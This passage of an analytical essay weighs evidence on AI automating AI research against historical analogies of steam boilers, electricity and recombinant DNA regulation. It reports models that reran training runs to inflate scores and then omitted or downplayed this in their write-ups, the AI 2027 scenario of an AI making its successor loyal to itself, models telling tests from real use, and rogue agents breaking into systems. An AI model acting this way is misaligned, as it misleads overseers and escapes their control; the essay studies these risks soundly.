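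*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published on Narayanan and Kapoor's website to accompany the Kirgis paper, objects that most such tests use narrow tasks with easily verified answers. Progress on them may therefore be weak evidence that AI can choose a worthwhile question or notice when an experiment is misleading. The objection is good for now, but the evidence for it goes out of date quickly, since newer models overtook the ones used in both experiments within months. If repeated tests of whole research projects still show little improvement in 2027, the sceptics' case will be much stronger. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds that AI researchers are divided over whether and when an intelligence explosion could happen.

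### OpenAI's loss record

The most striking evidence of faster progress is OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which Pachocki (2026) released in November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each piece that actually came next. Lower loss means better prediction.

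*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, covers the pretraining loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5. All were tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of their training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

This calculation shows that something changed, but it doesn't show that AI research by AI was the cause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that pretraining loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved greatly in those years, mostly through later stages of training that this loss does not measure. The sevenfold figure is high partly because the earlier line is so flat.

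In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, offers an ordinary explanation for the sudden drop. The writer suggests that OpenAI had trouble scaling up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of human research at once, and used the computing power that had built up in the meantime. The writer does not claim to know this happened, but argues that METR should have treated it as the default explanation. If so, the gains should tail off when the backlog runs out, whereas a feedback loop should keep loss falling fast without a matching increase in chips. Pachocki himself spoke of an avalanche of AI-made advances in pretraining as a future possibility, conceivably as soon as 2027.

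There are also doubts about the measurement. According to Mowshowitz, Ord is concerned that the shape of the graph might be an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that the test sample is small, though Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the drop. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which adds Anthropic's own loss record, notes that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader indices of capability show no such break in trend. METR's tentative explanation for the mismatch is that models differ in how well they use additional output.

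Progress on those broader measures had sped up earlier, for a different reason. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found faster progress on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models improved two to three times as fast as others. The three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics. The fourth, a machine-learning test in which models get only five attempts, showed no acceleration.

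Anthropic's progress sped up in late 2025, later than OpenAI's, and some people credited coding agents. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist, another pseudonymous writer, suspects that Anthropic got the benefit of reasoning models a year after OpenAI did. Each company's rate of progress roughly doubled once. If AI assistance had caused a further acceleration, we would expect OpenAI's progress on these measures to have sped up a second time.

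### From faster research to loss of control

The best-known account of how runaway research could end in loss of control is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published in April 2025. In the scenario, a fictional company uses AI to speed up its progress in algorithms by 50% in early 2026. By September 2027, it runs 300,000 copies of a system that is better at AI research than any human and thinks about 50 times as fast. The company's algorithms then improve about 50 times as fast as they would with human researchers alone, and would improve even faster if it had more computing power for experiments. The staff can no longer follow the work. They ask the system to design its successor, and the system tries to make the successor loyal to it instead of to them. In one of the two endings, the company carries on and AI eventually kills almost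 everyone, while in the other, people slow down in time to regain control.

The scenario is a story with numbers attached and was not presented as evidence. It is useful because it shows that the disaster requires more than speed. The system must also have aims its makers did not intend, and they must put it in charge of its successor when they can no longer check its work.

Chan and colleagues describe the same danger in general terms. As people do less of the research, they lose chances to notice problems, and eventually the expertise to fix them. A misaligned system could "poison" the development of its successors. Speed makes these problems worse, and the *Technical primer* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that faster progress could outpace the work of measuring what systems can do and testing safeguards. But Chan and colleagues also note that AI could speed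 up safety research. Kaplan argues that, while developers remain uncertain about alignment, they must avoid recursive self-improvement without oversight.

Epoch AI's experiment offers some evidence on whether people can still oversee the research, unlike loss curves and counts of merged code. Both models reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described some runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but barely mentioned them in its write-up, and Sol left its reruns out. Owen and Bye were unsure how far this was deliberate cheating.

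A sceptic about speed would see this as another bottleneck, because a company gains less from automated researchers if people have to check everything they report. Someone worried about control would see systems that misreport their work to the people who depend on it. Both are right, and a company in a hurry could remove the bottleneck by checking less. Owen and Bye found the reruns because researchers went through the submissions of a few models. A company with millions of automated researchers would have to leave most of the checking to other AI systems, and Chan and colleagues consider reliable oversight by AI an unsolved problem.

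## Is AI like steam power and electricity?

People who fear runaway research assume that rapid progress inside an AI company would soon change the world outside it. Narayanan and Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists, expect that change to take decades. In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI with electricity, the internet and the machines of the Industrial Revolution, which transformed society while people stayed in charge of them. The history of steam and electricity supports their claim about speed better than their claim about safety.

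### From a new method to a changed economy

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages that people often treat as one. Invention is developing a new AI method, such as the large language model. Innovation is turning the method into something people can use, such as an agent that writes code. Adoption is one person or firm deciding to use it. Diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which may require new laws and new ways of organising work. Benchmarks mostly measure invention, so a model can pass a law exam years before it changes how lawyers work.

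The harm that mistakes can do slows the later stages down. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, could learn chess in hours by playing against itself because losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better cars collect better data, but this took more than two decades because each round had to be safe enough for real roads. Medicine has the same problem. A sepsis-detection tool made by the health software company Epic seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the infection.

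Low-stakes uses spread slowly too. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. These figures predate today's agents, but they still show that counting users is misleading without measuring how much they use the product.

In a July 2026 conference talk published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan called adaptation the last and slowest stage. He thinks it will take decades and has hardly begun, even among software engineers, who adopted AI early. Writing and debugging code was only about a third of their work, and they still have to find out what customers need and take responsibility for what they release.

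His team also measured whether agents are reliable enough to work alone. An agent that scores 70% on a test may succeed every time on 70% of the tasks, or it may have a 30% chance of failing any given task. A company could use the first agent for the tasks it can do, but could hardly leave the second unsupervised. Over about two years, leading models became far more accurate, while their reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points.

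This is good evidence that AI will take time to replace workers, but much weaker evidence that it will take time to do harm. An agent too unreliable to employ could still be dangerous. A hospital needs a system that works nearly every time, whereas someone trying to break into a computer may need to succeed only once. If each attempt independently had a 3% chance of success, a hundred attempts would give a 95% chance of at least one success.

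### Keeping power away from capable systems

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities may keep increasing indefinitely. They divide the route to loss of control into two steps. Capable systems first gain power, and people then lose control of them. Those who fear superintelligence tend to think nobody could prevent the first step, so they rely on alignment to prevent the second. Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on preventing the first. They want developers and users to give AI only the access it needs for a task, make its actions reversible where possible, and install circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a set limit. They expect businesses to do much of this anyway, because poorly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes.

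They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or not, and better measurements settled the question.

In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips takes over the world's resources to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody would give such a system that much power. They say a robot that stole paperclips when asked to fetch them quickly would fail long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

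That reply works well against the worry that a machine will take instructions too literally, but less well against the worry that it will behave properly only while people are testing it. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can detect it by examining a model's internals and using other AI. But Bengio and colleagues reported that some models can already tell a test from real use, so a good record in minor jobs may be poor evidence of how a model would behave in an important one.

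### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock and limit the damage, to nonproliferation. Nonproliferation means limiting how many people can obtain powerful AI, for example through licences, export controls or a ban on models that anyone can download. They argue that the knowledge to build such models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so governments would need ever harsher measures to keep the restrictions working. If everyone relied on a few approved models, one flaw could also affect all of them at once.

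They would rather fund early-warning systems, protect whistleblowers, and help hospitals and software companies strengthen their defences. Most of these measures would help whatever AI turns out to be. But they concede that some of their proposals, such as encouraging freely downloadable models, could make a superintelligence harder to control, so governments still have to judge which danger is more likely.

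In May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson challenged Narayanan and Kapoor on safety in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. He accepted much of their economic argument but thought AI's unexpected abilities might justify extraordinary regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor answered in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They wrote that their case on misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability, and on how well society prepares. It does not depend on AI spreading slowly, because an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to adopt it.

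An agent that escapes its restrictions does not have to wait for companies to approve a purchase or for workers to retrain. Slow adoption of AI might limit how many important systems the agent could reach, but it would not slow the agent itself down.

Some history supports Narayanan and Kapoor. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict encryption software because criminals might use it, then dropped most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. For years, defenders have repaired their own systems using freely available programs that find security flaws far faster than people can. The Hugging Face break-in is a more recent example. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, Hugging Face could not use the leading American models to defend itself because the Trump administration had made the companies behind them limit the models' cybersecurity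 abilities, so Hugging Face turned to Chinese models.

That example shows that a restriction can hurt defenders, but not that open access would have prevented the break-in, which OpenAI's own agents carried out during testing.

### High-pressure steam, 1800 to 1915

Nancy Leveson, an American computer scientist who studies accidents, compared boilers with computers in a 1992 lecture, *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*. She was thinking of ordinary programs that control dangerous equipment. She warned that engineers were again putting a powerful technology to use before they understood how it failed.

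James Watt's engines ran on steam at little more than atmospheric pressure. High-pressure steam could drive a smaller, lighter engine, which suited boats and locomotives, but it could also burst the boiler. Watt considered it too dangerous and refused to build such engines. After his main patent expired in 1800, Richard Trevithick in Cornwall and Oliver Evans in Philadelphia developed them.

In 1803 one of Trevithick's boilers exploded at Greenwich and killed four men. Trevithick complained that Watt and his business partner, Matthew Boulton, were spreading misleading accounts of the accident to harm him. He later wrote that Watt had said he deserved hanging. Trevithick also added a second safety valve to the design, and a lead plug that would melt if the boiler ran short of water.

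Watt, who built steam engines himself, warned that high-pressure boilers would kill people. He was right, but heeding his warning would also have helped his own firm. A ban would have held back the railways, and engineers eventually learned to make the boilers safe.

People took a long time to learn to use steam power safely. The US commissioner of patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people between 1816 and 1848. Owners competed on speed, and some crews held the safety valves shut to get more power. Leveson points out that boiler technology lagged behind engine technology, and that inventors designed safety devices without knowing why boilers exploded. Many of the devices worked less well than their inventors promised, and the crew often got the blame.

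The Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, began to investigate boiler explosions in 1830 with money from the federal government. Its committee watched water boil through glass windows in a small experimental boiler, tested safety devices, and measured how heat weakened iron and copper. The experiments did not support some people's belief that water turned into explosive hydrogen when it touched red-hot metal. They also showed that a slow rise in pressure could cause a violent explosion, although many engineers had expected only a leak or a tear. In 1836 the committee recommended detailed rules.

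Congress passed a much weaker law in 1838, a few months after the steamboat *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati and killed more than a hundred people. The law required inspections but did not specify what inspectors should look for. Opponents argued that the government should not interfere with private property, and that owners had every reason to protect their boats. Explosions continued, and in 1852 Congress required pressure tests, limited the working pressure, and set up a federal service to inspect boilers and license engineers and pilots. Accidents became less common, though in 1865 the *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi and killed more than a thousand people.

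The steamboat laws did not cover boilers on land. In March 1905 a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Massachusetts passed a boiler law in 1907. In 1915 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a national model code, which states and cities adopted one by one. By then, people had been using high-pressure boilers for more than a century.

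Narayanan and Kapoor list steamboats among the industries where companies competed at the expense of safety until regulation stopped them. The historical record supports this, but they don't mention how long regulation took. Congress passed the 1852 law sixteen years after the Franklin Institute made its recommendations. Congress already knew what to require from the experiments the institute's committee had published, but it acted only after repeated disasters.

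### Slow factories and Edison's warning

Electricity is the best evidence for gradual economic change. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economist Paul David showed that electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and that the large productivity gains did not come until the 1920s.

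In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried power from it to each machine. At first, many owners replaced the engine with an electric motor but kept the shaft and belts, which saved little. The larger gains came when every machine had its own motor. Owners could then put up lighter, single-storey buildings, arrange machines in the order of the work, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. Few owners wanted to scrap a working steam plant to do this, and those who switched had to retrain their workers.

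Narayanan uses this history to argue that AI agents will not be drop-in replacements for workers. The comparison is a good one, but an AI agent may be able to help a firm reorganise around it, which an electric motor could not do. That could shorten the forty years considerably, though it would not remove the need to persuade people, change laws or wait for old contracts to end.

Electricity also had a dispute over safety. Edison's company sold direct current, which it could supply economically only within about a mile of a power station. George Westinghouse's alternating current could travel much further, because transformers raised the voltage for transmission and lowered it for the customer. In 1888 Edison's company published a pamphlet warning that alternating current was deadly. Edison also let Harold Brown, an electrical engineer, use his laboratory for experiments that killed dogs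 with alternating current. Brown then helped New York State choose Westinghouse generators for its first electric chair. In 1889 a New York newspaper published letters showing that Brown had been working with Edison's company.

The danger was real, though. In October 1889 a lineman named John Feeks touched a live wire above a busy Manhattan street, and a crowd watched his body burn. The city soon began cutting down unsafe overhead wires. Edison's side lobbied unsuccessfully for legal limits on voltage, and alternating current won the market because it was cheaper to transmit. In 1892 Edison's company became part of General Electric, which also sold alternating-current equipment. Insurers, who had to pay for electrical fires, and engineers worked out wiring standards, and the first National Electrical Code appeared in 1897, 15 years after Edison's power station opened.

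Watt and Edison each warned of a real hazard and proposed a remedy that would mainly have restricted a competitor, so it makes sense to judge the hazard and the remedy separately. AI companies that call for limits on frontier models differ in that the limits would also restrict their own products. But a costly rule can still favour a large company over a small one.

The electrical code came much sooner than the boiler code, perhaps because insurers had money at stake and could refuse to cover a badly wired building. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's hope that ordinary commercial pressure can do much to make AI safer. Such pressure helps less with a disaster too large for any insurer to pay for.

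### Boilers had no goals

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, disputes the whole comparison in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They expect AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, and to become so capable that any calculation about what it cannot do will be irrelevant. If they are right, the forty years that factory owners needed would reflect how human managers work, and would be a poor guide to organisations that AI could run or design.

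Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) objects that AI is far more unknowable than electricity or the internet. This objection alone is weaker than it seems, because people used boilers for decades without understanding why they exploded. But AI systems, unlike boilers, can change their behaviour in response to the people studying them.

The pressure tests of 1852 were useful because a boiler behaves the same whether or not an inspector is watching. A boiler that withstood well over its working pressure in the test would probably withstand its working pressure on the river, at least until it corroded. An AI system that recognises a test may behave differently afterwards. It may also get round a safeguard while pursuing some other aim, as Omohundro suggests in his argument about the off switch. A boiler has no aims, and when its safety valve was kept shut,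 the crew had done it.

Copying weakens the comparison because a flaw in an AI model is present in every copy, so thousands of agents could fail together. When one boiler exploded, the boiler on the next boat was no more likely to explode that day. But copying also strengthens the comparison, because a developer can correct all the copies it controls in one update, while boiler owners had to replace faulty boilers one at a time. This advantage disappears if the model has copied itself to computers the developer does not control.

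The most serious difference is whether people can learn from accidents. The 233 explosions killed about 11 people each on average, and engineers, newspapers and Congress could study what had happened. Even so, they needed decades and hundreds of accidents to agree on a remedy. A society could not learn this way from a failure that killed everyone or left people permanently without control. Yudkowsky and Soares rest much of their case on this point.

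Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that AI will have many small failures before a large one, and that a resilient society will learn from them. The July 2026 break-in was a small failure of this kind. It did real damage, but people noticed it and could investigate it afterwards. Platformer reports that more than 40 companies and other organisations soon formed an alliance to develop open security tools, though Platformer regards the alliance mostly as a lobbying effort.

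People can learn about large failures from small ones only if the two have similar causes. Engineers can learn a good deal about boilers bursting at high pressure from one that bursts at moderate pressure, because the metal fails in the same way. An AI failure might be less informative. Developers could train away the behaviour they noticed and leave a better-hidden version of it, or a much more capable system could fail in a way that weaker ones never could. Neither outcome is certain, and it would also be wrong to assume that people can learn nothing from early failures.

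The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) applies a different sense of "normal" to the break-in. The sociologist Charles Perrow coined the term "normal accident" in the 1980s for accidents that a system's design makes inevitable sooner or later, because its parts interact in complicated ways and too quickly for people to intervene. Calling an AI accident normal in this sense is no reassurance, because it could still do more harm than society could bear.

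### Where the two camps agree

In November 2025, Kapoor and Narayanan and three of the *AI 2027* authors set out where they agree in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The article grew partly out of a two-day workshop where some of them tried and failed to find strongly held disagreements about the near future. Both groups accept that AI will be a normal technology until someone develops "strong AGI", which they define as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, but faster and more cheaply. They also agree that if someone developed and deployed such a system within ten years, it would not be normal at all.

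They therefore disagree largely about how such a system could come about. *AI 2027* argues that a company could build it by automating AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would have to learn from long experience in the outside world, which would slow its development. Steam and electricity are evidence about the period before strong AGI, but they cannot show how long that period will last.

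The groups also agree that nobody has solved alignment, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and should not let current ones control critical systems by themselves. Both want independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, and both think a company that made rapid progress in secret could be dangerous. They disagree about what to do once AI becomes more capable than people. *AI 2027* predicts that controls other than alignment will fail then and treats alignment as essential, while Narayanan and Kapoor put more trust in them.

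### How the comparison has held up in 2026

The economic half of the argument has held up well so far. Thompson, whose economic argument Narayanan and Kapoor summarise, found in May 2026 that US growth was about average, unemployment was below 5%, and even some jobs that seemed easy to automate were growing. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this at an early stage. These findings are also consistent with *AI 2027* for the period before strong AGI, so they do not favour either view.

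Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about capability have looked less secure over the past year. In 2025 they predicted that AI would not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, because they thought people were already close to the limit of what anyone can foresee. AI roughly matched skilled forecasters in the summer of 2026. That doesn't contradict the prediction, which will have been a good one if AI stops improving at about this level.

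The joint statement has held up less well. Its signatories expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently, and that it would not work autonomously for long periods before strong AGI arrived. Within a year, the Riemann hypothesis had been proved with AI, and the Hugging Face break-in had taken place without a human directing the individual steps. Narayanan argued in July 2026 that AI was nowhere near making the surprising connections behind great discoveries, apart from a few possible exceptions in narrow fields. That autumn's mathematical results make this hard to maintain. They fit better with another of his claims, that AI improves fastest where it can check its answers, since a proof can be checked without a factory or clinical trial.

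In July, Narayanan also said the whole framework is correct "unless and until" some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, makes AI's future effects very different from its past ones. Even then, he doubts that much would change at once, because a system that designs its own successor might only become faster or cheaper, and a new drug would still need years of trials. This argument is persuasive about medicine and employment but less so about loss of control, which could begin in the few companies and computer networks where AI already works with little supervision.

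Even people who take the possibility seriously disagree widely about how soon the condition might fail. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, of *AI 2027*, sees a greater than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. His opponent in the debate, the researcher Ege Erdil, puts the chance at about 20%. Even 20% is far too high for a government to plan only for the slower future.

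In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation that will measure progress towards recursive self-improvement and study how institutions can adapt. They want resilience to become central to managing AI's risks and call it the most neglected defence today. Their own theory suggests it may stay neglected, because hospitals, schools and power companies would have to adopt new defences through the same slow process that delays AI's benefits. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the US government is bad at the ordinary policymaking this requires. Steamboat owners and Congress took decades to adopt precautions that engineers already understood, and boilers changed little from year to year in that time, whereas AI developers now release more capable models every few months.

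## Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1982: scientists who paused their own work

In 1974 a group of molecular biologists asked their own profession to stop certain experiments before the work had harmed anyone. Congress, by contrast, regulated steamboat boilers only after hundreds of explosions. People who want to slow AI often cite the biologists as a precedent.

Scientists make recombinant DNA by cutting pieces of genetic material from different organisms and joining them. They usually put the result into bacteria, which copy it whenever they divide. They most often used *Escherichia coli*, strains of which live in the human gut and can swap genes with other bacteria there. Biologists feared that *E. coli* carrying a toxin gene, resistance to antibiotics or part of a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory, settle in people and spread.

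### The letter of July 1974

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was the first to pause his own work. In 1971 he was preparing to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. According to Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned Berg to object to putting the combined genes near a bacterium that grows in the gut. Berg had not planned to put them into bacteria, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, but he postponed the experiment because he could not be certain that his staff were safe.

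Other scientists did not pause their work. By the summer of 1973, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, where it worked. Scientists who heard about this at a conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to consider the risks, and the academy asked Berg to do so.

In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a one-page letter to *Science*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked researchers worldwide to postpone two types of experiment. One would give bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not already have. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. They asked only for careful thought about experiments that joined ordinary animal DNA to bacterial DNA. The eleven signatories included Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, the co-discoverer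 of DNA's structure. They wrote that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and accepted that the delay would sacrifice some worthwhile research.

Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the halt. Some had already argued against such caution. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes Francis Black of Yale, who complained in 1973 that safety precautions would use up grant money and delay progress against cancer. He said researchers who believed in that goal should accept some risk.

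### Asilomar: containment to match the risk

In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to lift the halt. Some lawyers and 16 journalists also attended. The organisers reported in the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that participants agreed most of the work should go ahead, with containment that matched the estimated risk as closely as possible.

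| Estimated risk | Example of an experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | No sucking liquids into tubes by mouth, and safety cabinets for work that produces a fine spray |
| Moderate | Copying DNA from primates in bacteria | Gloves, air pressure kept low so that air flows inwards, and bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
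| High | Making a virulent human pathogen resistant to more antibiotics | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treated exhaust air, and rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

The participants thought a few experiments too dangerous for any existing laboratory. These included copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, copying toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make harmful substances.

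They also agreed that protection should be strictest at the beginning and change as evidence came in. The statement lists what nobody yet knew, such as how long laboratory bacteria survive outside and whether foreign DNA would help or hinder them. It also says that many of the dangers might turn out to be smaller than suspected.

The Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* points to another motive for the scientists' agreement. Many participants feared that Congress would legislate if they failed to agree, and they saw setting strict rules themselves as the quickest way back to work. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence of how dangerous they thought the research was.

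### The NIH guidelines

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research in the United States, turned the Asilomar principles into detailed guidelines and released them in June 1976. The guidelines set four grades of laboratory, P1 to P4, and three grades of biological containment, EK1 to EK3. EK1 meant using K-12, a laboratory strain of *E. coli* that was unlikely to colonise the human gut. For EK2, scientists had to weaken the strain genetically until only about one bacterium in 100 million was expected to survive outside the laboratory. EK3 required them to confirm this by feeding the bacteria to animals.

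A litre of dense culture can contain a trillion bacteria, so even at a survival rate of one in 100 million, about 10,000 could survive a spill. For this reason, the guidelines combined weakened bacteria with physical barriers, and the Asilomar participants worried about large volumes.

The guidelines were not law. In *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress, Johnson (1982) explains that they applied only to NIH-supported research until other federal agencies adopted them too. Most companies complied voluntarily. NIH could enforce the guidelines by withdrawing funding. In 1980, Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to treat two patients with recombinant DNA without authorisation. NIH penalised him through his existing grants and limited his chances of new ones for three years.

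### Cambridge, Massachusetts

On 23 June 1976, the day NIH released its guidelines, the Cambridge city council held a hearing on Harvard University's plan for a recombinant DNA laboratory. Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, written from the critics' side, reports that after a second crowded hearing in July, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on work that needed a P3 or P4 laboratory. The council later extended the moratorium by three months.

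The council also wanted a board to review the research. The city manager, James Sullivan (1976), explained in a letter to the council why he had not chosen scientists. He wrote that the dispute was between scientists, and that it would be extremely difficult to find knowledgeable ones who had not already made up their minds. He also rejected a mixture of supporters and opponents, because he expected them to spend their time trying to sway the neutral members. He picked local residents instead, including a nun, a structural engineer, a businessman and an infectious disease doctor.

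According to the local news site Cambridge Day, the board met twice a week for four months and heard both sides as a jury would. In December it unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some extra conditions. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, tried to ban the work altogether, but his amendment failed, according to Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research*.

The Cambridge City Council passed the *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) by nine votes to none. The ordinance required weakened bacteria for all P3 experiments, banned anything riskier, and set a fine of $200 a day. Laboratories also had to check, as far as they could, whether the bacteria were surviving in their workers' intestines. These checks would guard against the feared accident and also produce evidence about it.

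### Who should judge the danger

Erwin Chargaff, a retired Columbia University biochemist whose measurements had helped Watson and Crick, objected to scientists policing themselves. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* reports that he saw an irreconcilable conflict of interest in letting NIH regulate research it also funded. One scientist scoffed that at Asilomar "the incendiaries formed their own fire brigade", according to Time's 1977 article *Doomsday*.

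The biologists had a real conflict of interest, but it gave them reasons both to be lenient and to look strict, since they wanted to get on with their experiments and also to keep Congress out. The conflict is therefore not evidence that the rules were too lax. It does explain why many people would not have trusted the rules even if they were exactly right, and Sullivan's board of residents was a sensible answer to that distrust.

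Chargaff also thought it reckless to interfere with the results of evolution. Robert Sinsheimer, a biologist at the California Institute of Technology, feared the consequences of breaching the natural barriers between species. Cohen replied, sarcastically according to Time, that evolution had also produced bubonic plague, smallpox and polio. His examples show that natural combinations of genes can be dangerous, but not that new ones are safe.

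Watson came to regard the halt he had signed up to as a mistake. Distillations magazine quotes him calling it "a silly emotional response", and in 1978 he wrote a piece called *Democratization of the Asilomar Folly*. He already knew from the 1974 letter that no risk had been demonstrated, so his complaint is stronger as a warning that a precaution can lead to political controversy. Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills to regulate the research between 1976 and 1979, by the National Library of Medicine's count. None passed, but the controversy took up to half of the NIH director's working time for more than two years.

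In 1977, a microbiologist made a better scientific case for the sceptics in *Darwin, Pasteur and the Andromeda Strain*, published in The Harvard Crimson. He argued that evolution and the study of epidemics already offered a good deal of evidence about the hazard, so biologists were wrong to act as though they knew nothing about it. Many molecular biologists had trained as chemists and knew little about how diseases spread, so the people who best understood the new technique were not the best judges of every danger it posed.

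### What allowed NIH to relax the rules

By 1977 specialists in infectious disease largely agreed that K-12 could not colonise a healthy human gut, and that a piece of foreign DNA was very unlikely to turn the strain into a dangerous germ. To cause an epidemic, a bacterium has to survive in the body, resist its defences and spread to other people, and K-12 had lost much of what it would need to do this during decades in the laboratory.

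In a study published in 1979, Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and their colleagues at NIH tested the hazard more directly. They put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents, into weakened *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice. Mice that ate the bacteria did not catch the virus. Injecting some forms of the recombinant DNA infected mice, but much less readily than the virus itself.

These experiments could have come sooner if the rules had been looser. NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, who issued the guidelines, wrote in the preface to his memoir that the Asilomar restrictions "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks". The polyoma test needed a P4 laboratory, and very few existed. A limit on dangerous work can also block the work that would show whether the limit is necessary. Exempting carefully contained tests of the hazard would help.

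Years without a known accident also reassured people, though that evidence was weaker than it looked. For example, if the risk of an accident were one in 3,300 per experiment, laboratories would still have about a 5% chance of completing 10,000 experiments without an accident. That risk might be acceptable for a minor infection but not for an epidemic. The researchers had also worked under strict containment, so their record could not show what would happen without it. The tests on K-12 and the mice provided part of that missing evidence.

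NIH loosened the rules in stages, starting where it had the most evidence. The first revision came at the end of 1978. In January 1980 NIH lowered the physical containment required for some experiments with K-12, the strain used in about 80% of studies, and in July 1981 it exempted K-12 research almost entirely. In 1981 David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, and Allan Campbell proposed making the guidelines voluntary. NIH's advisory committee rejected the proposal in February 1982, voting 17–3 for simpler guidelines that remained compulsory for NIH-funded institutions and kept advance review for certain experiments. Johnson wrote in 1982 that many people now believed the early estimates of risk had been exaggerated.

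Even so, NIH could have moved faster. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who later served on the committee, argues in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the main fault of the 1976 guidelines was that they had no clear procedure for changing them, which made any proposal to relax them look like an attempt to break them. He estimates that Asilomar and the guidelines delayed the research by two or three years at most. He still thinks the early caution was reasonable, because nobody in 1975 had a firm basis for estimating the harm.

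### How well the comparison fits AI

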